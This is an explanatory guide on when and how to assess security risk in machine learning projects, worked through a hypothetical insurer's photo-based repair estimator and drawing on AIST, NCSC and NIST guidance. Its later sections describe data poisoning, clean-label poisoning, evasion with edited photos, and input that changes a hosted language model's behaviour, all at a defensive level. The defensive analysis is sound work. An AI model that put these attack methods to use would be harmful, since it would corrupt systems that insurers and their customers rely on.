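# Assessing security risk in machine learning projects, from prototype to operation

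## How machine learning projects differ from conventional software projects

The behaviour of machine learning software comes from data, whereas in a conventional project programmers write the rules themselves. Machine learning programmers write a training program and run it on many examples to produce a model, a large set of numbers that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a price. This changes the order of the work, which matters for security because established methods for finding how an attacker could harm a system begin with a description of that system. A machine learning team may have no settled description until it has built and measured several models.

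A hypothetical car insurer wants a model that estimates repair costs from photos that customers take after an accident. The team first tries the model on past claims for which the insurer already knows the repair bill. Next, it runs the model alongside an adjuster, the employee who decides what the insurer pays. In the last stage, the insurer pays claims under €1,500 based on the model's estimates, without human review.

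### The conventional order

Conventional software development moves from requirements to design, then to code, then to tests. Engineers call the strict form of this sequence the waterfall model. In a common variant, the V-model, every design document has a matching test. Small tests check single parts against their detailed design, and the last tests check the finished system against the requirements.

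Suppose the insurer orders an ordinary web portal for uploading claims. The requirements state who may log in, which files the portal accepts and who may see them. A security analyst can read the design before anyone writes code. She can trace where a customer's file enters, which database stores it and which staff accounts can open it, and ask at each point what a dishonest customer or an outsider could do. If she finds a missing check, the team only has to change the design. Many teams work less strictly and make a new plan for each short cycle (agile development), but they too can usually say what a login page should do before they write one.

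Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) has published a guideline on the quality of machine learning systems since 2020. According to the fourth edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), a programmer who writes decision rules one by one in conventional software has to think through the conditions under which each rule applies. Machine learning derives the rules from examples and skips this analysis, so AIST concludes that the analysis at the very start of the project matters more. A condition that the team overlooks there will probably stay hidden through data collection, training and testing, and show up only in the final system test or in operation. For example, if nobody at the insurer thinks of photos taken at night in the rain, such photos will be missing from both the training data and the test data, and the test scores will still look fine.

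More analysis at the start only partly solves this problem, though. As AIST points out, a team that could list every condition in full detail could write an ordinary program from the list and would not need machine learning. People choose machine learning for problems whose conditions are hard to list this way. Each project team therefore has to decide how much to analyse by hand and how much to leave to the training.

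### Accuracy that nobody can specify in advance

The insurer's managers might ask for estimates within 10% of the final bill in 95 claims out of 100. No one can tell from a design document whether that is possible. It depends on whether the photos show all the damage (an intact bumper can hide a bent frame), how consistently garages charge for the same damage, and how many claims the archive holds for unusual cars. The team has to train a model and measure its accuracy. The result may then change the requirement. If the model does well on dents and scratches but badly on structural damage, the managers may settle for a system that handles only small claims. The €1,500 limit in the example is a requirement that came out of the experiments in this way.

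The same difficulty appears in contracts. According to AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (third edition, the latest in English), a client who commissions a machine learning component often cannot give the contractor clear performance targets or acceptance criteria. Sometimes the only firm request is to train on a particular dataset, and analysis then tends to show that more data is needed. AIST's scale for performance requirements includes a level 0 for projects whose purpose is to discover what the performance measure should be. A fixed target can also mislead, because a client who supplies the data and requires a stated accuracy on it has, AIST notes, taken on responsibility for whether that data suits the product. If the data is poor, the whole project may have to go back to the client.

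Performance goals also compete with one another. AIST gives the example of an event that occurs once in a million inputs. If training needs 100 examples of it, a dataset that keeps the natural proportions would need 100 million records, which few projects could accept. The team can give the rare event extra weight instead, but the model may then perform worse on ordinary cases, and the team has to train it to find out how much worse.

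### The AIST phase model

AIST describes this kind of work using a process model with three phases. Teams can map their own processes to the model's terms, but they do not have to follow it.

The work begins with a prototype phase, which AIST also calls the PoC (proof of concept) trial phase. Before anyone defines the functions of the whole system, the team finds out what performance is attainable, what could degrade it and why. AIST lets the team proceed by trial and error, provided the adequacy of the results is checked again in the main development phase. Client and contractor should agree beforehand when the prototype phase ends and what will be passed on to the next phase. AIST's diagram of possible outcomes includes the key factors for the requirements, the learning algorithm and the basic architecture. It also includes a performance indicator, a trained model, a risk list and plans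 for testing, each followed by a question mark. So a project may leave the prototype phase with an algorithm and an architecture but no list of risks.

A prototype can run outside the laboratory. AIST counts trials in the real operating environment as part of the PoC when they run under different conditions from the final product, for example under human supervision. It also treats everything learned in an early stage of operation as prototype knowledge for the next stage. The insurer's second stage, in which the adjuster is in charge, is therefore both live operation and a prototype of the unsupervised system.

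The main development phase starts when the team has confirmed the functional requirements and ends just before operation. The team first follows the waterfall model. It defines the system, analyses the risks, divides the system into components, sets requirements for each and fixes the goals of the final integration test. It then develops the components without machine learning, such as the insurer's payment software, through a conventional process, either waterfall or a disciplined form of agile development. For the machine learning component, the team uses an evaluation loop, in which it repeatedly changes the data or the model, trains the model and measures the results.

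AIST breaks the loop into four parts, and the insurer's team would go through them roughly as follows.

1. In the requirements analysis for the machine learning component, the team turns "good estimates" into statements about data: which vehicles, which kinds of damage, which light.
2. In data composition it collects photos for each of these cases, removes unusable ones, generates variants by rotating images or changing their brightness, and attaches the right answer (the label) to each photo, here the repair bill. It then splits the result into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models and a test set.
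3. In iterative training it chooses the structure of the model and its hyperparameters, the settings that people fix before training. It trains several candidates, compares them on the validation set and converts the best one for the machines that will run it, for instance by storing its numbers at lower precision.
4. In the quality check it measures the converted model on the test set, and also on disturbed data, such as photos with added noise, to see whether the answers stay stable.

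Many projects convert the model only after checking its quality. AIST warns that this quality may then change or deteriorate in operation, so the projects may have to validate the model again.

The model departs furthest from conventional practice after a failed test, when the team may have to return to any of several earlier steps.

| Where the problem appears | Where the team returns | At the insurer, for instance |
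|---|---|---|
| Validation of candidate models | Model structure and hyperparameters | The team trains a larger model |
| Comparison of the trained model with its specification | Design of the dataset | The team collects more photos of vans |
| Test of the converted model | The model, the training data or the machine learning requirements | The team drops structural damage from the scope |
| Integration test of the whole system | Part of the requirements analysis, then the entire model-building loop | The upload software shrinks photos so far that scratches vanish |
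| Monitoring in operation | Retraining, followed by a new test before release | New car models arrive with costlier parts |

In the V-model, a failed test usually means that someone built a part wrongly. In a machine learning project, the part may be as good as the data allows, and the team may have to change the requirement instead. Returning to earlier stages is therefore expensive in ways that are easy to overlook in a schedule. AIST observes that when a trial extends the requirements, the team may have to extend or correct its labels, which is very expensive and can make labelling inconsistent between labellers. Teams also cannot realistically repeat every data check in each iteration. AIST notes that they often miss the final check that everything still fits together, and asks them to record what they did at each step so that they can trace the effect of a partial change.

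The monitoring and operation phase lasts as long as the system does. AIST says it is needed because the analysis before release may have failed to capture the real environment, and because the environment may have changed since the team gathered its data. Some teams retrain the model in the development environment, test the result and release it. Others let the system keep learning automatically while it runs, which leaves no natural point for anyone to check the new model before customers use it. Because even an update meant to improve the system can make it worse, AIST wants projects to plan for the operating period, including contracts, from the beginning.

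### The fourth edition and two older models

The fourth edition kept this model but moved it from chapter 4 to a reference chapter near the end. Its list of changes includes new quality characteristics and a larger treatment of security, but no new phases. A failed test still leads back to the model, the data or the requirements. The web page for AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* lists the English version of the fourth edition as "to be published". The Japanese text is still in use, for example as an appendix to the *Data quality management guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI). AIST's newer work consists of separate guidelines for other kinds of system, most recently the *マルチモーダル AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), which covers models that handle several types of data.

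The fourth edition adds a more candid account of how the phases blur together. AIST describes the whole as a hybrid, with a top-down process around an iterative core, and considers a team that finishes its supposed main development and then finds that the specification must change. This would be a serious setback in a waterfall project, but AIST writes that an iterative project simply turns out to have still been in the PoC stage, and that the effort is not lost because what the team learned goes into the next version. After such a return to the PoC stage, however, the results must be as consistent as if the team had redone the work from that point onward.

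This view is sensible for planning, but it creates a problem for security analysts. A specification that an analyst assessed as final last month may turn out to have been a draft, in which case her assessment was provisional too.

Earlier process models already included loops. CRISP-DM, a data mining model that a group of companies published in 2000, has six phases, from understanding the business through preparing data and modelling to deployment, with an arrow from evaluation back to the business question. In 2019, Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft described nine stages, from model requirements to monitoring, in which evaluation and monitoring can lead back to any earlier stage. Neither model has a stage for security. AIST's version is more useful for assessing security risk because it connects the loop to the waterfall steps where risk analysis is normally done.

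### The loop around a hosted language model

Many teams no longer train a model. They rent access to a large language model from a company that runs it on its own servers. Such a model produces text in response to text, and often accepts images too. AIST's guideline for generative AI, *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025), notes that few companies in the world can build the most advanced of these foundation models. Most developers therefore work with a ready-made one.

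Suppose the insurer took this route. The team would write a prompt, the instruction that accompanies every claim, and set up the system to look up documents such as a parts price list and pass the relevant pages to the model with the photos. Then it would run past claims through the system and compare the estimates with the bills. If the estimates were too high, the team would reword the prompt, replace a document, change how many pages the search returns or try another provider's model, and run the claims again. The team still repeats the evaluation loop, but each round can take minutes because no training is needed after a change. However, the team can no longer fix a weakness by changing the training data, and usually cannot inspect that data.

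According to AIST, the developer of a conventional prediction model knows its final use and can set quality targets for it, but the developer of a foundation model cannot know the final uses. The company that builds a service on a foundation model can manage quality only from the adjustment stage onward. No development contract divides the work between the two, so AIST assigns testing, accountability and quality in operation to the service builder, who has to study whatever quality information the provider releases and make up for any gaps alone. Only the provider has some of the important information, such as the nature of the training data. An annex to the fourth edition, AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントにおける AI の新潮流への対応*, therefore advises service builders to choose a provider who discloses enough. This is good advice, but it leaves the insurer dependent on what providers are willing to publish.

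Measuring quality is also harder, at least when the output is prose. The team can check a repair estimate against a bill, but it has no comparable figure for a letter explaining to a customer why the insurer will not pay the full amount. *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), a collection of cases by the industry group AIQMI, puts the difficulty of defining clear criteria for free text first among the problems of using language models. It describes using another language model to grade the output during development, then continuing to evaluate the logs once the system is live.

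The input to a generative model also affects security because it can change what the system does, as well as what answer it gives. Developers rely on this when they write the prompt, but customers send input to the same model, so they can also change what it does.

### Security vocabulary and the two pipelines

An asset is anything whose loss, exposure or corruption would harm its owner, such as the insurer's claim photos, its model or the money it pays out. A threat is a possible cause of such harm, such as a customer who edits a photo to raise the estimate. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat succeed, such as a model whose estimate jumps when a few pixels change. AIST follows ISO/IEC 27000, the international vocabulary of information security, for these terms. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers, as AIST explains, estimate it by multiplying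 the two and use the word only for harm, whereas in finance it also covers gains.

In a security risk assessment, a team works out how an attacker could harm a system, judges the likelihood and damage, and ranks the results so that someone can decide what to do. In AIST's procedure, the team identifies the system's assets and stakeholders, lists possible attackers and the points they could reach, works out threats and vulnerabilities from these, and estimates the effect of each. Ranking is necessary because no team will find every threat or have the means to counter all those it finds. The team repeats the assessment at intervals during operation because the system and its surroundings change.

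AIST uses the term "AI security" only for risks that arise through the trained model, such as an edited photo that fools it. Conventional security deals with risks such as a burglar breaking into the development server or a malformed file that crashes the image reader. The insurer needs both kinds of analysis, and a team of data scientists may well forget the conventional kind. AIST defines graded levels for safety, performance, fairness and privacy that a project can look up. It sets no levels for security and asks for a risk assessment instead, so the project has to use that assessment to determine how much protection is enough.

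Such an assessment has to cover two pipelines. The training pipeline turns collected data and existing models into a finished model. At the insurer, it includes the claims archive, the garages' bills that serve as labels, the image model that the team downloaded as a starting point, and the training program. The inference pipeline takes a user's input to the running model and returns or acts on the output. At the insurer, it runs from the customer's phone, through the upload and resizing of photos, to the model and then to the rule that releases payments under €1,500. Japan AISI's *Data quality guide* (2025) similarly distinguishes a build phase before deployment from a use phase after it, with data playing an important part in each.

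The training pipeline passes the finished model to the inference pipeline. In AIST's terms, the running component consists of an inference program and a trained model that the program loads as a fixed input, while the training program is usually not deployed. This separation helps identify where an attack enters. Poisoning alters training data to make the model misbehave, so it enters through the training pipeline. Evasion alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, and enters through the inference pipeline. The separation is less clear when a system learns while it runs, because the training program is also in operation and a customer's photo may be an input today and training data tomorrow. It is also less clear with a hosted language model, where most of the training pipeline belongs to the provider and the prompts and documents that the team keeps changing are in the inference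 pipeline.

### Too early to assess, too late to change

AIST places its first security risk assessment once the team has written the external specification, which describes what the system does as seen from outside, and its second when the developers deliver a verified product. Both assessments rely on an earlier analysis of the business impact and a defined set of requirements. The insurer has neither in the prototype phase. To estimate what a fraudster could gain, an analyst needs to know how much the model may pay out unsupervised, but nobody has proposed the €1,500 limit yet, and it is unclear whether the adjuster will stay.

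By the time the specification exists, the team has already chosen the archive, the garages whose bills count as correct, the model it downloaded and perhaps the hosting company. These are security decisions, although the team made them with accuracy in mind. Later accuracy tests may not expose a bad one. AIST notes that simple numerical evaluation cannot detect maliciously inserted data, so the team has to rely on knowing where the data came from. If the test data is also contaminated, the tests will not reveal the problem at all, and no general method exists for finding contamination in outside data before training.

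AIST proposes letting teams work freely in the prototype phase and checking the results again in the main development phase, with the option of applying some of the later discipline early to save work. That freedom is well justified, because most early models are abandoned and fully assessing each one would waste effort. But the less willing the team is to discard what it built, the less effective the second check will be. A team that carries its data, labels and trained model over from the prototype has much more to lose from an unwelcome finding. If the insurer trains on the garages' bills for eight months before asking who could have tampered with them, it may have to collect the data again.

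## When to assess risk during a project

A project can avoid assessing everything too early or too late by assessing risk several times, each time covering only the decisions that will soon become hard to reverse. Assessments can take place before the first experiment, during the prototype phase, at the gate into main development, inside the evaluation loop and before release. A gate is a decision point that a project may pass only if it meets stated conditions. Published methods differ on how much of this work a team should do before it trains anything.

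### The case for starting before training

Teams that run many models often automate training, release and monitoring, a practice called machine learning operations (MLOps). *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds security tasks to all four stages of MLOps and defines eight roles to carry them out. Most of the analysis takes place in the first stage, before anyone trains a model.

| Stage | Work that bears on security | Roles |
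|---|---|---|
| Research and planning | Set business goals, operating context and legal requirements; identify assets; model threats and assess risks; set security goals, requirements, controls and policies | Business stakeholder, with outside security experts |
| Design | Design the architecture; choose the model, the data source and the technology | Solution architect |
| Development | Collect and prepare data; train, validate and export the model under the chosen controls | Data engineer, data scientist and software engineer, coordinated by the MLOps engineer |
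| Deployment | Test resistance to attack; automate the pipeline; monitor performance and security; respond to incidents; update | DevOps engineer (automated release), MLOps engineer (operation), SecMLOps engineer (security tests and incidents) |

The threat model from the planning stage describes the system's assets, its possible attackers, and what they can reach and do. Zhang and colleagues want it early because an attacker can strike before there is a product, by slipping bad examples into the first dataset or tampering with a ready-made model. They argue that patches after release cannot adequately repair such damage. They also expect everyone on the team to know something about security. Data engineers should understand attacks on incoming data, and data scientists should understand attacks on the model. (The paper's summary table of roles appears to swap the knowledge these two need,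 so the running text is the better guide.)

Other organisations support an early start. According to *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), designing for security from the beginning takes significant resources but prevents costly redesigns. Microsoft took a similar view in 2021, when it released a framework for assessing the security of AI systems across the whole lifecycle, from data collection onwards. In Microsoft's experience, a narrow focus on attacks against the model oversimplifies the problem.

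Much of the early work could still be wasted if the design changes. At the insurer, part of an early threat model would apply to any design. Whichever model the team picks, the claims archive contains personal data, dishonest customers want higher payments, and a garage that supplies bills influences what the model learns as the right price. But the team has no rule for automatic payments yet, so a list of controls for that rule would be guesswork. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless put the choice of controls in the planning stage too.

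The order of the stages is also a problem, because the architect chooses the model and the data source after the planning stage. The first threat model therefore cannot cover the particular archive or base model (the ready-made model that the team trains further) that the project ends up using. Zhang and colleagues list no second threat model at that point, although they expect the architect to be good at threat modelling. They do not describe a prototype phase either. Their worked example is a pedestrian detection system, whose purpose is clear without experiments, so little early analysis is wasted. At the insurer, the experiments determined what the managers could ask for. The framework can accommodate such a project, since Zhang and colleagues present it as a method for each project to adapt.

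### The case for a free prototype phase

AIST leaves the prototype phase unrestricted and rechecks the results later, but also treats it as preparation for the risk analysis. The insurer's team might discover, for example, that a shadow across a car door raises the estimate by several hundred euros. Nobody would have predicted this from a design document, and a customer who noticed it could exploit it.

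By the time of the recheck, however, the data source, the base model and the interface may be fixed. AIST recommends that developers who obtain a dataset or a pretrained model verify that it is authentic, for instance through a digital signature. They should also check whether the provider is credible, ask how it collected the data or trained the model, and in some situations put these points in a contract. These steps are fairly easy when the data arrives, but a year later the supplier may have lost the records or gone out of business.

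If the developers cannot confirm how the data originated, AIST tells them to assume that an attack is possible and to use techniques that search for poisoned data. NCSC recommends those techniques only as a last resort, because they have been tested mainly in academic work. A team that puts off asking about the data's origin may end up relying on an unreliable search instead of a simple enquiry. NCSC also warns that a project that starts in a less secure research environment may pick up vulnerabilities that are hard to remove when it becomes a product.

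The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because AIST also wants the security risk assessment to cover the entire lifecycle, and points out that attacks during data collection may not cause damage until the system is in operation. A sensible compromise is to let the team experiment freely and leave detailed controls until it knows what it is building, but to record the origin of every dataset, base model and outside tool from the first day. Little work is wasted if the prototype fails, and if it succeeds, the team already has the information it will need at the gate.

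### What the team knows and can still change

Before the first experiment, the team knows what the business wants, which data it could use and who supplies that data, but not whether a model will work or how much authority the model will have. Almost everything is still easy to change, including the idea, so the assessment can be short and concentrate on data and motives. NCSC suggests a high-level threat model that the team refines during development. It also suggests questions that the team can consider without a finished model, such as what would happen if the error rate suddenly rose, and how anyone would find out, since nobody can rely on the model to detect this. At the insurer, nobody might find out until the quarterly accounts, and the managers should know this before they consider automatic payments.

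During the prototype phase, the team learns roughly how accurate a model can be and under which conditions it fails. The team can still replace the base model with another round of training and has not yet promised anyone a particular interface, so this is a good time to compare base models for security as well as accuracy. AIST notes that the risk of evasion is greater when a system uses a public model without modification, or when developers train it on a single public dataset, because an attacker can then practise privately on the same model or a close copy. NCSC advises teams to try simple, interpretable models first and to justify anything more complex. It also suggests that teams working in short cycles (sprints) review security in each one. At this stage, the review can consist of updating the record of origins and a list of unresolved concerns.

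A full security risk assessment first makes sense at the gate into main development, when the team can finally describe the system from outside. AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第 4 版* (fourth edition, 2023) places the first of its two assessments there. Under the guideline, the findings go to the developers as part of their instructions, divided into those that the design must deal with and those that the operating staff will handle. The interface, the payment limit and the adjuster's role are still easy to change because they exist only on paper, but new data or a new base model might take months. The assessment should therefore also state which parts of the prototype the team may keep, must rebuild or must throw away. AIST recommends finishing this work before the design of the data and model is complete, so that developers can build the protections alongside the parts they protect.

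In the evaluation loop, the team has real models to attack, but each one may last only a few days. The team can easily change the training settings, the mix of data and the treatment of the input, while a change to the requirements sends it back to the gate. It cannot repeat a full assessment in every round. Zhang and colleagues propose automatic checks in each run of the pipeline, including data validity, leakage of private information and resistance to altered inputs. People need to reassess the risk when something the threat model depends on changes, such as the supplier of photos. AIST offers an optional additional assessment when the team reviews its design, and NCSC advises taking the attacker's point of view again at each key design decision. Some fixes also have side effects. For example, AIST notes that training a model to resist altered inputs may increase the risk of attacks on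 privacy, so the team has to repeat the privacy tests after such a fix.

Before release, assessors can inspect the finished system, but only its outer parts are still easy to change: limits on payments, the number of requests per customer, the amount of detail in the output and the share of cases that go to a human. AIST's second assessment confirms that the developers have built the planned protections and resolved the open problems, and that the operating staff are ready for their role. NCSC also calls for a formal security review before a model goes into production. The assessment before release produces a decision for or against release, with the evidence and a list of the remaining risks. If it shows that the training data is unreliable, the project may have to go back several months.

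### Trial operation as a full lifecycle

These five moments suit a project with a single release, but many machine learning systems enter service in steps. AIST gives the example of a project that passes through gates as it moves from desk tests to a test operation with human staff, and then to full operation without them.

AIST treats each operating stage as a complete development lifecycle. The test operation has its own concept, system definition, risk analysis, requirements, tests and monitoring. When it ends, the team takes what it has learned into a second lifecycle, with its own risk analysis. AIST marks the required quality as low for the supervised stage and high for the unsupervised one, and wants the team to raise its goals at the same time as it removes human supervision.

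The team may still use the trial as an experiment for the future, unsupervised system, but it owes today's customers a proper assessment of the system handling their claims. Supervision lowers risk only for harm that the supervisor can see and prevent, and a leak of customers' photos is just as serious when an adjuster is supervising the model. A trial without incidents is also weak evidence that the system can withstand attacks, because a fraudster has little reason to study the model while the adjuster makes the decisions. The trial may therefore show how accurate the model is for honest customers without showing how well it resists fraud.

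### How thorough each assessment should be

AIST sets no levels for security, so it ties the assessment to how strong the requirements are for safety, performance, fairness and privacy. Safety covers economic harm, which AIST grades from 0 to 4 by severity and by whether people can prevent it.

| Expected economic damage | Unavoidable | Avoidable through human oversight | A human always checks or operates |
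|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens the survival of the business | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Seriously undermines its operations | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Considerable or specific damage | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Minor loss of profit | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

AIST does not expect a team to assign level 3 or 4 to a machine learning component. If the result is that high, the team should reconsider the design of the whole system to reduce the risk from the model.

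The level affects how much analysis the team has to do. In the fourth edition, AIST requires a team at level 0.1 to consider and record the main causes of poor quality. At 0.2 the team must analyse the risks of the whole system reasonably completely and document the analysis. At level 1 it must also study earlier work in the field and use a method such as fault tree analysis, which works back from a failure to the combinations of causes behind it. AIST has yet to define the additional requirements for levels 2 to 4.

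These rules cover problem analysis in general, and AIST gives no formula for deriving the depth of a security assessment from them, so a team has to decide that itself. The same steps are a reasonable start, provided the team looks at all four qualities. The insurer's photos show number plates, driveways and sometimes people, so its privacy requirements are high from the first experiment, even though a wrong estimate then costs the insurer nothing.

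An advantage of having no security scale is that the assessment automatically becomes more demanding when the system gets more authority. A weakness is that the table includes severity and human control but not the attacker's motive, so two systems with the same level may attract very different amounts of fraud.

### A schedule up to release

The schedule below combines early records of origin with AIST's gates and full assessments. It has separate rows for supervised and unsupervised operation because their risks differ.

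| Moment | Questions | People | Output | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first experiment | Whose data will we use? Who would gain from a wrong result? What harm would rule out the project? | Business owner, data scientist, a person with security experience | One-page threat model; list of data sources | Every source has a named owner and a permitted use |
| Each new dataset, base model or outside tool in the prototype phase | Where does it come from? Who could have altered it? Could we replace it later? | Data engineer or data scientist; security specialist on request | Entry in the record of origins | The team knows the origin and version, or bars the item from the product |
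| Gate into main development | What will the system do, for whom and with what authority? Which parts of the prototype will stay? | Business owner, architect, data team, security specialist | First full assessment; security requirements; decision to keep, rebuild or discard each part | No part of unknown origin remains; every high risk has an owner and a planned protection |
| Each round of the evaluation loop | What has changed? Has any protection become weaker? | Data scientist, MLOps engineer; security specialist if a data source, the base model or the interface changes | Test results, filed with the model version | Results stay within the limits that the team set at the gate |
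| Before a supervised live trial | Who can now reach the model? Can the supervisor judge independently? | The same people as at the gate, plus the supervisor | Assessment of the trial; list of what to measure | A human decides every case, and the team can stop the trial at once |
| Before unsupervised operation | What did the supervisor catch? What replaces her? How much could we lose before anyone notices? | Business owner, security specialist, operating staff, former supervisor | New full assessment of the exact version for release | Protections work in tests; the business owner accepts the remaining risk in writing |

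Few teams can assign eight roles to eight different people, and a small team may give several roles to the same person. The mix of knowledge matters more than the job titles. Microsoft wanted researchers, machine learning engineers, security architects and security analysts to take part in its assessments because each group controls a different part of the system. It also helps if someone other than the model's builders decides at each gate whether the project has met the conditions.

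A project with no supervised trial skips the fifth row, but its last assessment then relies on guesses about what a human would have caught. A team using a hosted language model can follow the same schedule with different items. Its record of origins lists the provider, the model version, the prompt and the documents the system looks up. The team should bring in a security specialist when it connects a new document source or lets the model trigger a new action, even if the change takes only a few minutes.

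### The insurer's three stages

In the first stage, the model runs on past claims. Its estimates affect nobody and no customer can reach it, so the assessment covers the data, the downloaded image model and the security of the machine that holds the archive. If the team learns at this point that the archive contains bills from four garages the insurer later dropped for overcharging, it can exclude them in an afternoon. If it finds out after the main development phase, it has to retrain the model, repeat the tests and explain why the accuracy figures have changed.

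In the second stage, new photos reach the model every day, and the adjuster decides each claim. If one inflated claim would be a minor loss, AIST's table gives a level of 0.1. This assumes that the adjuster checks the model's estimate. If she sees the estimate first and has many claims to finish, she may approve it without checking. The team could ask her to enter her own figure before the estimate appears, at least for a sample of claims. It should also decide whether to use photos from the trial in the next training set, since that would let customers influence what the model learns as well as what it estimates.

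The trial should also record what the adjuster does besides estimating. She may recognise a dent from an earlier claim, notice that the rust is older than the accident, or telephone a garage whose bills look odd. These checks are security controls, but nobody wrote them into the requirements because they were part of her job. They are lost when she no longer handles the claims.

In the third stage, the insurer pays claims under €1,500 based on the estimate alone. The model may be unchanged, but the risk is different. A manipulated photo now leads directly to a payment. A fraudster learns from the payment which manipulation worked and can refine it for the next claim. He can also split a large repair into several small claims to stay below the limit. An error that the adjuster would have corrected can now recur every night until somebody notices.

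For a single claim, the loss is still minor, and the level in AIST's table rises from 0.1 to 1 because nobody is there to prevent the loss. But the €1,500 limit applies to each claim, not to the total, so a group that submits 400 false claims of €1,400 each would collect €560,000. If the insurer regards this as considerable damage, the level is 2. The team should choose the row in the table based on the total loss possible before detection, which it can estimate only if it knows how quickly someone would notice the false claims.

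The team therefore needs to assess the risk again at the gate before this stage, even if the code has not changed. It has to replace each of the adjuster's checks, for example by comparing new photos with old claims, or accept the loss that will follow from dropping it. It could also hold payments for a day and have an adjuster review the unusual ones. That would move the system into the middle column of the table and reduce the level for considerable damage from 2 to 1, provided the adjuster has the time and information to stop a bad payment.

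### Signs of bad timing

The clearest warning sign is a prototype that is renamed as the product. The project gets a launch date and a new logo, but the model, data and server stay the same, and nobody can say when the gate took place. File dates often reveal this. If the model that will go live is older than the requirements it should meet, the team has carried it over from the prototype phase, and someone should check whether it met the conditions for being carried over.

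A human check can also be removed without anyone noticing. The insurer's payment rule may have a setting for the highest amount it releases without approval, which is zero during the trial. An employee can change it to 1,500 in seconds, and because this involves no new software, the usual release procedure may not apply. The insurer should treat that setting as a gate and restrict who may change it.

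An assessment can also describe a model that is no longer in use. NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new one, because it may give quite different results, particularly in cases that the old model could barely handle. A report on "the repair cost model" is of little use if the team has trained thirty of them since. NCSC recommends recording which dataset each model comes from and storing a secure hash, a short code that is computed from the model file and changes if the file does. If the assessment includes this code, anyone can check whether it matches the running model. If it doesn't, the team has to find out what changed and repeat the tests that depend on it, but it doesn't have to start again, since most of the threat model may still apply.

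The recommendations can also show that an assessment was badly timed. If they all concern monitoring, filters and limits on use, and none concerns the data, the base model or the design, the assessment may have come too late for anyone to consider changing those. An assessment that came too early tends to list threats that would fit any machine learning system, without naming a supplier, a user or an amount of money. The team can use such a list as a starting point but should not count it as the full assessment at the gate.

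## Mapping the training and inference pipelines and their threats

The full assessment at the gate into main development begins with a map of the system showing where data enters, what happens to it and who can access it. Security analysts have long drawn such maps for ordinary software, but for a machine learning system they also have to include the training pipeline, which is easy to leave out because it may be idle while customers use the product.

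### Drawing the map

The team first lists its assets. The insurer's team will think of the claims archive, the model and the money, but it is more likely to forget the repair bills that serve as labels, the test set, the program that shrinks the photos and the setting for the payment limit. Zhang and colleagues gave the team behind their pedestrian detector a template with three headings (data, models and algorithms). The template helped the team identify an algorithm it might otherwise have missed, which matches image features to words. In *STRIDE-AI*, Mauri and Damiani distinguish seven kinds of data asset, from the requirements to the model's answers. They list training data, validation data and test cases separately because an attacker can do different damage with each.

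The next step is to draw a data flow diagram, which shows external entities (people or systems outside the team's control), processes that change data, stores that keep it, and the flows between them. In the insurer's diagram, the external entities are the customers, the garages, and the website that supplied the base model.

In the training pipeline, the claims archive holds customers' old photos and the garages' bills. A labelling step matches photos to bills, a preprocessing step resizes the photos, and the training program uses the result and the base model to produce a new model. An evaluation step tests the new model on a test set from the same archive, and the approved version goes into the model store.

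In the inference pipeline, photos pass from the customer's phone through the upload service to the running model, and the app shows the customer the estimate. When he confirms the claim, it goes to the payment rule. A log keeps the photos, the estimate and the payment. Another arrow leads from the log back to the archive, because the insurer plans to retrain on recent claims every few months.

The team then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Photos cross one at the upload service, bills cross one on their way into the archive, and the base model crosses one when the team downloads it. A single boundary around the insurer's own computers would miss the arrow from the log to the archive. Although both are on the insurer's servers, customers chose what the photos passing between them show.

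The team can describe the attackers using the six capabilities set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Who might have it at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Add or change training examples | Garages; customers whose claims enter the archive |
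| Control over labels, or the lack of it | Choose the "right answer" for an example | Garages; the employee who matches bills to photos |
| Model control | Change the numbers inside the model | Publisher of the base model; staff with access to the model store |
| Source code control | Change the training program or a library it uses | Maintainers of open-source libraries; contractors |
| Testing data control | Alter what the finished model receives | Every customer |
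| Query access | Send inputs and see the answers | Every customer, because the app shows the estimate |

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the system, including the training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about the system and can only use it as customers do. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. The insurer should expect grey-box attackers, since anyone can download the same base model.

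Finally, the team goes through every element and asks what each attacker could do there. A useful answer is one sentence that names the attacker, what they change, where they change it and the harm. For example, "a garage inflates its bills, so the model learns prices that are too high" gives the team an idea of whom to check, while "data poisoning" is too vague to act on.

### Attacks on the training pipeline

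Poisoning usually begins where the team collects its data. The training program adjusts the model until it reproduces the examples, whether the bills in them are honest or padded. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes poisoning that lowers accuracy everywhere from poisoning that changes the answer for chosen inputs. A garage that overcharges for one type of van would cause the second kind, perhaps without knowing that the model exists. Vassilev and colleagues trace poisoning to a 2006 attack on software that recognised computer worms and a 2008 attack on spam filters.

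The map should show labels separately because they often come from a different party than the rest of the data. Mauri and Damiani studied a system that predicts failures on an energy grid. Devices at the power stations sign the sensor readings, so an outsider cannot easily insert false ones. But the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, and the signatures don't stop someone there from swapping them. The insurer would have the same gap if its app signed every photo but nobody checked the bills. An attacker without access to the labels can still try clean-label poisoning, altering only the photos. A reviewer who compares photos with bills would find nothing wrong.

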